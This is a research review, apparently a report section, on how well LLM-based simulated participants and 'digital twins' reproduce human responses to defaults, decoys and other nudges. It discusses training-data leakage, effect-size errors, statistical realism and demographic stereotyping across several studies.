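Hyper-rationality fits the first two results but cannot explain why a default moved the twins by 34 points on organ donation. Twins too rational to follow defaults should have ignored that default too. The first two results fit because a decoy gives no reason to prefer the target, and someone with a firm view on green energy should choose the same supplier whatever the default is. Hyper-rationality also fits other parts of the mega-study, where twins did much better than people on factual questions about fees and surcharges.

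The accuracy prompts don't fit hyper-rationality well either. They led the twins to share more true headlines and fewer false ones, but twins given no prompt were no more likely to share true headlines than false ones. A reader who could tell them apart and cared about the difference would not have needed a reminder. The twins were easier to nudge than people in this experiment, although the nudge pushed them toward better behavior.

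Leakage is a better explanation for the twins' organ donation choices. The wording was identical to the published version, Johnson and Goldstein's result is famous, and the twins came close to that result instead of matching their human counterparts. A general tendency to give socially approved answers should also have made twins more likely than people to become donors under opt-in, but they were about equally likely to do so, or slightly less.

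The other results show that new wording alone does not determine whether twins show an effect. The accuracy experiment used new headlines, but the twins still behaved as the literature predicts. In the green-energy task, only the company names were new, so a model that knew the published experiment could easily have recognised the scenario. Leakage can explain both results only if the model learned the accuracy finding much better than the green-energy one. That could be true, but nobody has measured how often either finding appears in the training data.

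The decoy result is the hardest to explain by leakage, though it isn't strong evidence against it. The attraction effect is among the best-known findings in marketing, and two products with an inferior third are easy to recognise even if the products are new. A model reproducing the effect from its training data should have chosen the target more often, but the twins had little room to do so.

The prompt may also have encouraged the twins to act out familiar biases through its instruction to allow for human biases. A model that recognises the organ-donation question can also identify the bias it is meant to demonstrate. The same instruction did not produce an attraction effect in the decoy experiment. Rerunning the experiments without the instruction would show how much it contributed.

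A cleaner test of leakage would change only the wording. Researchers could give some twins the original organ-donation question and others a reworded version with the same default, and do the same for green energy. People would also need to answer both versions, because rewording can change the human effect. If rewording shrank the effect in twins but not in people, leakage would be the likely reason. The mega-study instead compared different decisions, which vary in topic and in how well known they are, as well as in wording. Its contrast between new and published material suggests leakage, and is fairly persuasive for organ donation, but does not prove it.

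Whatever the cause, a company that validated these twins against the famous organ-donation result would have been misled. The twins would have passed that test, but they missed most of the default effect for green energy and were wrong about how people now respond to the organ-donation question.

### Checks with other models

GPT-4.1 was no longer a leading model by 2026, but Peng and colleagues found that other models did not make significantly better twins overall. They repeated the experiments with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the participants' earlier answers. Setting the temperature to zero slightly improved the original GPT-4.1 twins. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on 10 million choices from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

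These checks included the decoy and default questions but do not show whether any of the other models responded to a decoy or a default as people do. Peng and colleagues compared the models on measures pooled over all outcomes, such as the accuracy score and the correlation between twins' and people's answers, and did not report attraction or default effects for each model. Only 5 of the 164 outcomes tested a well-known human bias, so reproducing those biases perfectly would have little effect on a model's overall score. The failure to show an attraction effect is therefore a finding about GPT-4.1 twins, and it is unknown whether twins based on Gemini 3 Pro would share it.

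Some of the same researchers have since made such reruns much easier with a free online platform. In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated all 19 experiments on the platform and got a valid response for 99.6 percent of about 197,000 answer fields at the first attempt. This shows the software can administer the surveys reliably, but it does not measure the twins' accuracy, since a twin that ignores every default can still give a valid response in each field.

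Arbour and colleagues provide a little evidence on a newer model, GPT-5.4. If a person had answered under opt-out, their GPT-5.4 twin answered under opt-in, and vice versa. The resulting estimates of the default effect had the wrong sign, at −28 points for organ donation and −20 points for green energy, compared with 4 and 25 points from people's own answers.

Each of these figures combines real and simulated answers, so they are not the GPT-5.4 twins' own default effects. With equally large groups, each figure is the average of the effect on people and the effect on twins. The twins' own effects would then be about −60 points for organ donation and −65 for green energy. That would mean they rejected the default option in most cases, which would be very unusual for a language model. An error in matching the answer codes between conditions could produce the same numbers, so they are weak evidence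 about how newer twins respond to defaults. The shares of GPT-5.4 twins that chose each option under each default would show which explanation is right.

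## Whether the changes models predict track the changes measured

The digital twins moved in the same direction as people under both the green-energy and the organ-donation default, but they understated the green-energy effect and overstated the organ-donation effect. As a result, the organ-donation default looked stronger than the green-energy default, when in people it was weaker. The twins' results would have correctly shown that defaults work, but would have misled someone choosing where to use one.

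### Direction, ranking, size and realistic answers

Researchers judge predictions by four standards, and they often report success on one as if it covered the rest. The first is direction, which is whether a prediction correctly states that an intervention raises or lowers an outcome. The second is ranking, which is whether a set of predictions correctly orders the interventions from least to most effective. The third is whether the predicted change is the right size. The fourth is statistical realism, which is whether simulated answers resemble real ones within each condition.

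Suppose a company tests four reminder messages, and they raise its subscription renewal rate by 1, 2, 4 and 5 percentage points. The table compares a model's predictions with those of a person who guesses 3 points for every message.

| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Message D | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Model's prediction | 6 | 10 | 18 | 22 | 11 |
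| Same guess for all | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Each of the model's predictions is four times the measured effect plus 2, so the correlation between predictions and effects is exactly 1. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, however steep the line is and wherever it starts. The model correctly picks message D as the best, but its predictions miss by 11 points on average. The person's predictions miss by only 1.5 points but don't help in choosing a message. If a reminder must add more than 5 points to be worth sending, none of the four is, but someone relying on the model's predictions would send any of them.

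A high correlation across many experiments doesn't guarantee that a model picks the more effective message within each one. Suppose two experiments on different topics each compare two messages. The first finds effects of 1 and 2 points where a model predicts 4 and 3, and the second finds 10 and 11 where it predicts 22 and 21. The correlation over all four messages is 0.99 because the model correctly predicts which topic people are easier to persuade on, but it picks the less effective message in both experiments.

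A score for predicting the direction of an effect means little without a baseline. Researchers mostly test interventions they expect to work, so a forecaster who always answers "it will work" can score well. Measured effects are also estimates, so a small positive effect can come out negative by chance, and a correct forecast then counts as a mistake.

### Ranking effects in survey experiments

The best evidence that models can rank effects comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of Americans and had it answer the survey questions as those people, either with or without the experimental material. They calculated each predicted effect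 from the difference between the simulated answers.

The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reports a correlation of 0.85, so a straight line through the predictions would account for about 72 percent of the variation in the measured effects. That version says that GPT-4 equalled or surpassed human forecasters, while the published version says only that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. This is still a respectable standard, because pooling forecasts cancels out some individual errors.

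Leakage does not seem to explain the result. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies. The published version of their paper also reports high correlations for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff, and for open-weight models. A new experiment can still closely resemble older ones, but generalising from older experiments is a legitimate way to forecast.

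The predicted sizes were much less accurate. According to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote a commentary on the published paper, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This matters when planning a trial, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher needs about 2,500 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 50 to 54 percent, and about 10,000 to detect a rise from 50 to 52 percent. A researcher who relied on a forecast of 4 points when the real effect was 2 would recruit a quarter of the people needed and miss the effect about 70 percent of the time.

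Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome, so knowing which topics people are easily swayed on doesn't help much. Predicting its results is therefore closer to the problem of choosing between nudges. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Matching the experts is a weak result if they also find such choices hard. Bickley notes that combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the experts may still have information that the model lacks.

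The choice of model can matter a great deal. In an older comparison, based on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions, GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 experts (0.87). GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated at only 0.07.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Companies that sell simulated participants can easily show that the simulated answers resemble real ones, because the comparison requires only ordinary survey data. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji tested whether simulations that produce realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used a trial in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 climate interventions or none. The interventions included reading a text on the scientific consensus,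 receiving information about changing social norms, and writing a letter to future generations.

The trial measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. Action was the number of trees, up to eight, that participants earned in a task. Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answer as each participant, based on a profile with details such as age, country, education, possessions and politics. If the real person had received an intervention, the prompt included its text.

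They then calculated two errors. The individual error is the average distance between a simulated person's score and the real person's. The effect error is the distance between the predicted and the measured average treatment effect, calculated separately for each country, intervention and outcome. For comparison, they fitted two standard regressions that predicted people's scores from the same profiles. The table gives both errors in points, averaged over the three outcomes.

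| Method | Individual error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Models, plain prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Models, prompt with real answers from similar people | 22.8–25.0 | worse than with the plain prompt in 8 of 9 cases |
| Models, prompt to reason from values to answers | mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

With the plain prompt, the models had 1.07 times the individual error of the regressions and 2.10 times the effect error. Judged only on realism, as measured by individual error, the two methods would have looked almost equally good.

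The regressions had an advantage, however, because Li and Ji fitted a separate one to each condition, using data from people who had already received the intervention. The ratio of 2.10 therefore shows how far a simulation falls short of real trial data, which a forecaster doesn't have for an untested intervention. A fairer comparison would be with a forecast that no intervention has any effect. That forecast could be hard to beat, since the average nudge in DellaVigna and Linos's government trials added only 1.4 points.

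Chance also contributes to every effect error in the table. The participants were spread over 62 countries and 12 conditions, or about 80 people per combination. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect measured on two groups of 80 will differ from the true effect by about 3 points on average. Much of the regressions' error could be this noise. If so, the ratio understates the models' real disadvantage.

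Action was the hardest outcome to predict. The models' individual error was about 15 to 18 points for belief and policy support, but 41 to 43 for action. Guessing 50 for everyone would never be off by more than 50 points, so the profiles apparently did little to help the models predict who would earn trees. Errors in the predicted effects were also largest for action, but the gap between models and regressions appeared for all three outcomes.

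Li and Ji also compared prompts as a researcher would have to before running a trial, using 5,093 people from the control group, for whom there are no treatment effects to check. A prompt that included the real answers of six similar people produced the most realistic answers. In the full data, this prompt increased the error in predicted treatment effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, the error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 points with Claude.

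Another prompt had the model infer a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations. But it did not consistently make the answers more realistic, so a researcher who chose prompts for realism could easily have rejected it.

It is odd that the examples did harm, because the six people in them came from the same condition as the person being simulated. The prompt for a treated participant included real answers from other treated people, which should have helped. An error of 44 points means that Claude's simulated treated participants differed from its simulated controls by far more than a short climate message could plausibly cause. Perhaps these small models handled the examples erratically, and other models may be harmed less. Whatever the cause, researchers can't detect an error in the difference between conditions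 from a control group alone.

The predicted effects were also barely more accurate in countries where the models' answers were more realistic (a rank correlation of 0.10), although the noise in such small samples would weaken any relationship.

Li and Ji repeated parts of the analysis on two other climate experiments. One tested 6 interventions against disinformation on 5,948 people in 12 countries, and the other tested 2 messages about the scientific consensus on 14,837 people in 27 countries. Again, realism did not consistently predict how accurate the effects were. Individual error and effect error also had different sources in all three datasets. In the main dataset, the choice of prompt explained less than 1 percent of the variation in individual error, while the prompt and its interaction with the outcome explained between 21 and 65 percent of the variation in effect error.

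These results are solid evidence that realism can't replace a test of the effects, but weaker evidence about how well current models predict effects. All three datasets are about climate change, and the three models were small, cheap ones that newer models had surpassed by 2026. The effect error also measures only size, so it doesn't show whether the models ranked the 11 interventions correctly.

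### When belief predicts action too well

Among the real participants, belief in climate change and work to get trees planted correlated at only 0.11, so belief accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in action. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation, even though Li and Ji asked about belief and action in separate prompts. The correlation was 0.49 with the examples and 0.75 with the prompt to reason from values.

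The simulation also overstated how closely the effects on belief and on action were related. Their correlation was −0.03 in people and 0.82 in the simulation with the reasoning prompt. A campaign designer relying on that simulation would expect a message that changes people's beliefs to change their actions too, but the trial does not support that.

Li and Ji edited some of the intervention texts to see what the simulated participants reacted to. When they reversed the argument of the scientific-consensus text, the model's overestimate of the text's effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, so the simulated beliefs depended on what the text argued. The simulated actions followed no clear pattern. Removing the persuasive parts of the text raised the estimate for action by 3.5 points, while reversing the argument lowered it by 1.3.

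They suggest that the models partly infer behavior from attitudes, and that this helps explain the errors in the predicted effects. There is good evidence that the models make this inference, but only weak evidence that it causes most of the error. The reasoning prompt produced the tightest link between belief and action and the lowest overall effect error. Telling the model to treat attitudes and behavior as independent increased the error for action by 2 to 3 points for each of the three interventions tested. Telling it that behavior changes less and more slowly than attitudes reduced the error by 2 points for one intervention, barely changed it for another, and increased it by 8 points for the third.

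If models do infer behavior from attitudes, they should have particular trouble with defaults, which can change what people do without changing what they think. The digital twins' weak response to the green-energy default fits this, but their strong response to the organ-donation default does not.

### Getting the direction right

Many tests measure only whether a model predicts the direction of an effect. The largest one on real-world behavior is *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, which covers 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. To forecast each result, a model read a description of the experiment and chose between the actual conclusion, its opposite, and a statement that the treatment and the outcome are unrelated. GPT-4o was right 78 percent of the time when it reasoned before answering. Random guessing would score 33 percent, but most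 published conclusions probably report some effect, so ruling out "unrelated" and guessing between the other two could score close to 50 percent.

The model got 71 percent of the conclusions right nearly every time and 18 percent wrong nearly every time, so asking it the same question again would rarely reveal a mistake. The paper attributes many of the failures to sensitive topics such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas, but in GPT-4o's best results, topic and tone together explained less than 2 percent of the variation in accuracy. Users therefore can't rely on the topic to tell which predictions to distrust.

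*Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, compared forecasting with simulation by giving GPT-4 Turbo 15 field experiments from marketing and information systems. The model's forecasts were right 66 percent of the time. When it answered as the participants, the simulated effects had the right direction for 48 percent of the conclusions that could be checked. On five newer papers, forecasting scored 60 percent and simulation 67 percent. The comparison doesn't settle which role works better, because there were only five simulated answers per version of each experiment and the automatically written instructions for participants left out many details.

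Two of the 15 experiments involved cues like those in the web shops. In the one about showing customers how popular a product is, the forecaster got all three conclusions wrong in all 30 attempts. In the other, about online recommendations and what people are willing to pay, it got all three right every time. The average accuracy of 66 percent doesn't show this variation, which matters to anyone interested in a particular nudge.

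Simulated participants did better in laboratory psychology. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 take part in 154 published experiments with 618 main effects. According to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, it reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, and it distorted the effect sizes. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a default works better on people in a hurry. Many practical questions about nudges concern interactions, because a designer usually wants to know whether a known effect will hold under new conditions.

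Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on three foreign policy experiments, giving it personas built from real participants' survey answers. The first varied whether a choice about an epidemic was worded as lives saved or lives lost. The second varied whether a military incident caused deaths and asked whether the incident was hostile. The third varied which country had proposed an agreement. For both the simulated individuals and people, the first two treatments had significant effects in the expected direction, and the third had no significant effect. Without personas, GPT-4o wrongly showed an effect in the third experiment too.

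The original researchers had also run the experiments on groups, some made up of equals and some with a leader who decided after hearing advice. In five of the six comparisons, the effects in simulated groups went in the same direction as in human groups, and in four they also matched on whether the effect was significant. Six comparisons are few, and guessing each direction at random would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time. In one of the mismatches, deaths made human groups of equals more likely to see the incident as hostile but had no significant effect on the simulated groups. In their discussions, the simulated members focused on the phrase "without further information" in the scenario and recommended finding out more.

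The human results had been public since 2022, and the epidemic question is a version of one of the best-known problems in psychology. The agreement could therefore come partly from leakage into the training data, at least for that question. The predicted changes also differed in size from the measured ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide which treatments to test on people.

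### Food nudges and the status quo

A model's score at predicting food choices can depend heavily on how researchers test it. Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, collected more than 200 effects from 74 articles on nudges and other policies meant to change what people eat, buy or throw away. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on some of these effects and had it predict others they held back. With the best prompts, it got the direction right 79 percent of the time.

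They then tested the model on 12 experiments that were unpublished when it was trained. It got about 6.6 right on average, or 55 percent, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 50 percent. Twelve experiments are too few to distinguish 55 percent from 50, but a model with a true accuracy of 79 percent should have got nine or ten right.

Several things could explain the drop. The held-back articles were already published, so leakage may have raised the score on them. The 79 percent came from the best of four prompts, and the two wordiest prompts scored 37 and 23 percent. Kaiser and colleagues note that two of the new experiments used financial incentives, which were rare in the training data.

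The predicted effect sizes are less accurate than their average error suggests. For the best prompt, the average error in the standardised effect size (Cohen's d) was −0.05. Kaiser and colleagues call this an absolute error, but an absolute error can't be negative, so overestimates and underestimates must have partly cancelled out. The reported variance implies that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 0.6. That is larger than the average published effect of a nudge, which is 0.43 before any correction for selective publication. A prediction for a single canteen or supermarket could therefore easily be off by more than the nudge's whole effect.

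Pilli and Nallur (2026) ran the closest test to a default in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. They had 1,648 people make decisions while chatting with a bot. Three problems tested framing, for example by giving the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. The other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what is already in place, by presenting one budget, investment or job offer as the existing arrangement. Some people first answered simple yes-or-no questions. Others had to compare a series of options described in terms of one another, such as an artist who performs as often as the second one and earns as much as the third.

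People showed both biases, and some of these effects were stronger after the harder conversation. Pilli and Nallur gave language models each person's demographic details and the preceding conversation, and had them predict the person's decision. Accuracy varied between the problems, but the predictions reproduced the biases and their increase after a harder conversation. This is encouraging because the increase is an interaction, a kind of effect GPT-4 recovered less than half the time in psychology experiments.

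The GPT-4 family matched people more closely than the newer GPT-5 did, both on individual decisions and on the pattern of biases. A model that reasons more carefully may be less likely to predict a careless choice, though the result could also be specific to these six problems. All six came from published research, so the models' training data could have included the original findings. It is less likely to have included how a confusing conversation about musicians changes the answers.

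### Why some tests look so much better than others

Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies judge accuracy by different standards. Predictions can rank effects correctly and still misjudge their size, so a correlation of 0.85 in survey experiments is compatible with an average error of 9 points in the climate trial. The predictions for the four reminder messages correlated perfectly with the results but were 11 points off. In the survey experiments, the predictions ranked the effects well but made them about twice as large as those measured. A study that reports 78 percent accuracy on direction does not contradict either the correlation in the survey experiments or the error in the climate trial.

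Accuracy also depends on the outcome being predicted. Most of the favourable results are for survey answers or hypothetical scenarios, where a model has to predict what people will say after reading a text. The worst errors in the climate trial were for a task that took effort. If more of the megastudies measured what people did, that could explain their lower correlations, but their interventions may also be harder to tell apart because the effects are more alike. The economics experiments show that models can often predict the direction of a change in behaviour, but they can still be badly wrong about its size.

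In most of these comparisons, forecasts were little or no less accurate for studies the model was unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-4 did at least as well on unpublished survey experiments as on the rest. The forecasts of economics experiments were most accurate for papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. This is weak evidence, because economists often circulate drafts for years before publication and the model may have seen them. But Chen and colleagues checked that their five newer papers had not been available in any form, and accuracy fell only from 66 to 60 percent. The exception is the large drop for food policies, which comes from 12 experiments and an old model.

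Further training can still help, despite this drop. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on people's answers in past experiments and improved their simulations of studies that were not in the training data (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). Individual answers contain much more information than a few hundred effect sizes, which may be why this worked better.

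Too few researchers have tried both simulation and direct forecasting on the same experiments with equal care to say much about which predicts better. The strongest correlations for survey experiments came from simulated respondents, while forecasting did better on the 15 field experiments and worse on the five newer ones. Forecasting has one practical advantage, since it produces no individual answers whose realism could mislead the user about the effect.

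*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common practice of validating a model in one setting and then treating its answers as interchangeable with people's in a related one. The results above show that this can easily fail, even when the settings are close. If a model correctly ranked ten advertising slogans in a survey, a retailer would have some reason to trust its ranking of ten new slogans, but little evidence about how many more customers the best slogan would bring in or what effect preselecting a product would have instead.

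## Whether models capture differences between groups of people

A retailer that preselects a product will usually want to know which customers the default influences. A model can misjudge how groups differ in their answers, such as how many younger and older customers choose the product when nothing is preselected. It can separately misjudge how much the default changes each group's choices. Most research on simulated groups covers only differences in answers. Ordinary surveys provide the data to test these, but testing how groups respond to a default requires a randomised experiment with enough people in each group.

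Suppose a nudge raises a product's share by 8 points among the younger half of customers and lowers it by 4 points among the older half. The table compares these results with the predictions of two imaginary models.

| | Younger customers | Older customers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% → 48% | 60% → 56% | +2 |
| Model A | 40% → 42% | 60% → 62% | +2 |
| Model B | 50% → 58% | 50% → 46% | +2 |

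Model A predicts the average effect and the starting shares correctly, but its estimate of the nudge's effect is off by 6 points in each group. A retailer relying on it would nudge everyone and gain 2 points overall, when nudging only the younger customers would gain 4. Model B wrongly shows no difference between the groups before the nudge, but a retailer relying on it would make the better decision and nudge only the younger customers.

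A test of average effects can't distinguish these two models. The survey experiments in which GPT-4 did so well tested only average effects, since Ashokkumar and colleagues inferred the effects from simulated samples of the whole American population.

### Why repeated runs are not a population

The simplest way to simulate a group of people is to send a model the same prompt many times. Halimeh and colleagues describe their grocery shoppers as 3,600 distinct agents, each modelled conceptually on a human participant. These agents were 100 runs for each of 36 combinations of model, reasoning setting and version of the store. Runs within a combination used the same instructions and differed only in the order of the products, which product the nudge favoured, and the model's own randomness. In some combinations, mainly with the two Claude models, the agents chose the favoured product in all or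 nearly all cases. This is good evidence about what those versions of Claude do in that store, but the runs do not represent a population of different shoppers who all follow the nudge. Another 10,000 runs would measure the same tendency more precisely but would not add any new shoppers.

The problem remains when a model's answers vary. If 62 percent of people choose an option, some may choose it every time and others never, whereas if a model chooses it in 62 of 100 identical runs, the chance was the same in every run. A nudge therefore has the same expected effect in any two groups of those runs, so the runs can't reproduce a rise of 8 points in one group of people and a fall of 4 in another. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares models with people on a set of consumer choices, built its answer distributions from repeated runs and acknowledges that this does not test differences between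 demographic groups.

### What a persona adds

To simulate different people, researchers have to give the model different prompts. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with three amounts of personal information in the Columbia mega-study. The "empty" persona contained nothing about the person. The demographic persona contained 14 facts, including age, education, income, religion and politics. The full persona, the digital twin, was built from the person's answers to 500 questions. The table shows how well GPT-4.1 matched the real people with each persona, averaged over the study's outcomes. Accuracy again reflects the average distance between simulated and real answers.

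| Information in the prompt | Correlation with the real person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (empty persona) | 0.080 | 73.4% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.145 | 74.6% |
| 500 earlier answers | 0.197 | 74.8% |

The empty persona's correlation is above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions, and the model's answers varied with the version. This correlation therefore reflects differences between surveys rather than between people. Adding personal information raised the correlation, but even the full twins' correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers.

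Accuracy hardly changed, which Peng and colleagues explain with an example. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a 7-point scale. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. The extra information is therefore more useful for ranking people than for predicting their individual answers.

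The correlation is low partly because the task is hard. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard machine-learning method, XGBoost, on the same 500 answers and some participants' actual responses to the new questions. Even when trained on 650 participants, its correlation with the remaining people's responses stayed below 0.29. It needed data from about 180 participants to match the twins, which were given nobody's responses to the new questions. By this standard, the twins ranked people fairly well, and much of the information needed to do better was probably not in the 500 answers.

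### Too little variety, too much demography

The twins' answers were less spread out than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140 of them. Predictions normally vary somewhat less than what they predict. For example, someone who guesses children's heights only from their ages will give all six-year-olds the same height, which may be the best guess available. But the reduced spread matters when simulating a nudge, because a nudge mostly moves people who are nearly undecided. If the simulated answers are too close together, the simulation will probably have the wrong number of these people and could overestimate or underestimate the nudge's effect.

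Peng and colleagues also conclude that the twins relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. Even with 500 of a person's answers, a full twin's answers were on average closer to those of the matching demographic persona than to the person's own. The average difference was 13 percent of the scale from the demographic persona, 18 percent from the empty persona and 25 percent from the real person.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The same model wrote all the simulated answers, so they share its tendencies. People's own answers also varied, differing by about 18 percent of the scale when they repeated the earlier questions. Even an excellent twin's answer could therefore be closer to another simulated answer than to the person's answer on a particular day.

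Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured stereotyping more directly. They gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to two surveys, the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers each demographic attribute explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

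The statistic η² is the share of the variation in answers that people's group explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5 percent for people and up to 67 percent for the models.

These are extreme cases. For a typical question and attribute, η² was 3 to 10 percentage points too high in the American survey and 3 to 14 points too high in the world survey, excluding one combination of model and prompt whose output was mostly unusable. Still, it was too high for most of the combinations tested, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than Claude Haiku 4.5 in both surveys.

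Stereotyping and low variety can easily occur together. If members of each simulated group give nearly identical answers, group membership will explain most of the remaining variation even when the gap between the groups is the right size. In this test, the gaps were also two to four times their real size. A company using the models to find the group with the strongest attitude would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The personas contained only five to seven demographic facts, so the results may be worse than for more detailed personas.

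### For whom the twins are more accurate

The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that the training data may represent some of these groups better. Another possibility is that moderates give more answers near the middle of the scale, where the twins' answers also tended to bunch. The twins would then score well for moderates without representing their views any better.

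Further training may narrow such gaps. Kolluri and colleagues report that training a model on people's answers in 210 experiments reduced a measure of unequal accuracy between demographic groups by 10.6 percent.

These inequalities all concern how accurately twins predict people's answers. A twin could correctly predict a wealthy person's answer on a scale and still be wrong about whether a default would change that person's choice.

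### Who responds more strongly

A simulation can produce an effect for every simulated person, which no experiment on people can do. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this effect as

τᵢ = g(1; xᵢ) − g(0; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the description of person i, g(1; xᵢ) is the model's answer with the treatment, and g(0; xᵢ) is its answer without it. The paper presents having both answers as one of the biggest advantages of simulation, because a real person can't answer a question for the first time both with and without a nudge. For the same reason, nobody can compare the simulated effect with the effect on the real person. Researchers can only test whether the simulated effects are right on average within groups.

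A difference in how groups respond to a decoy or nudge is a statistical interaction, and GPT-4 reproduced interactions less reliably than average effects in psychology experiments. People trained in economics should be less affected than laypeople by how a choice is worded, but according to *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), an earlier comparison found this pattern in only one of the models tested.

Zhu and colleagues tested 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic for group differences in their foreign policy experiments. GPT-4o's simulated respondents agreed with people in 91 combinations, or 84 percent, and in all 91 neither showed a significant difference. Six significant differences appeared only in people and eleven only in the simulation. Always predicting no difference would have matched the results from people in 102 combinations, or 94 percent.

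People showed about as many significant group differences as chance alone would produce, which is five or six in 108 tests at the usual 5 percent significance level. The groups may not really have differed, in which case the model's main error was to produce differences between them.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared group differences in people and models, using an experiment on political news. In the experiment, 522 Americans rated the accuracy of headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headlines, and others also saw a label with an AI system's verdict, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three models then rated the same headlines while playing the role of each participant, based on the person's political affiliation and, where available, details such as age and education. The table shows how much of the variation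 in ratings each effect explained, excluding variation due to the other effects.

| Raters | Average effect of the labels | Difference in that effect between political groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | negligible |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.2 came close to the average effect in people but showed almost no difference between liberals, moderates and conservatives. That error would have mattered little here because the human difference was so small. The two small models showed a difference at least four times as large as the one in people. Gemma would have misled a researcher most about groups, because politics affected its ratings far more than the labels did, while the reverse was true of people.

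These percentages have no sign, so they don't show whether the political group that responded most was the same in people and in a model. Hoq and Weninger also compared the changes in ratings for each combination of headline, political group and label. The correlation with people was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. But a model could score well without capturing group differences if it lowered its ratings for "Inaccurate" and raised them for "Accurate" in every group.

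### Attentive people and their twins

The Columbia data include one direct comparison for a menu effect. People who took longer over their choices showed a compromise effect, which became significant at 0.61 standard deviations above average attention. If attention is normally distributed, roughly the most attentive quarter of participants were above that level. The twins of attentive people showed no compromise effect.

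The twins had little chance of getting this right, since their prompts did not include how long their human counterparts spent on the new questions. The human result is also exploratory and uncertain, because Peng and colleagues found no influence of attention on the attraction effect or on either default. One result this strong among four tests would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the difference between people and twins in the influence of attention is just short of significant (p of about .06). The result is worth testing in a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that twins miss how attention changes a person's response.

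### Differences between countries

A company or government may want to know whether a message tested in one country will work in another. The climate trial in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* covered 62 countries. Differences between countries accounted for 0.8 to 1.6 percent of the variation in errors in individual answers, depending on the model, but 11.8 to 16.1 percent of the variation in errors in predicted effects. The share rose more in the two other climate experiments, from 0.3 percent for individual answers to 29.2 percent for predicted effects in one, and from 4.9 to 53.9 percent in the other. A model can therefore seem about equally realistic in every country but predict effects much less accurately in some than in others.

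Realistic answers for a country also don't show that a model predicts effects accurately there. Only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the 10 countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most accurate and the 10 where its predicted effects were most accurate. Picking 10 countries at random would give an overlap of one or two.

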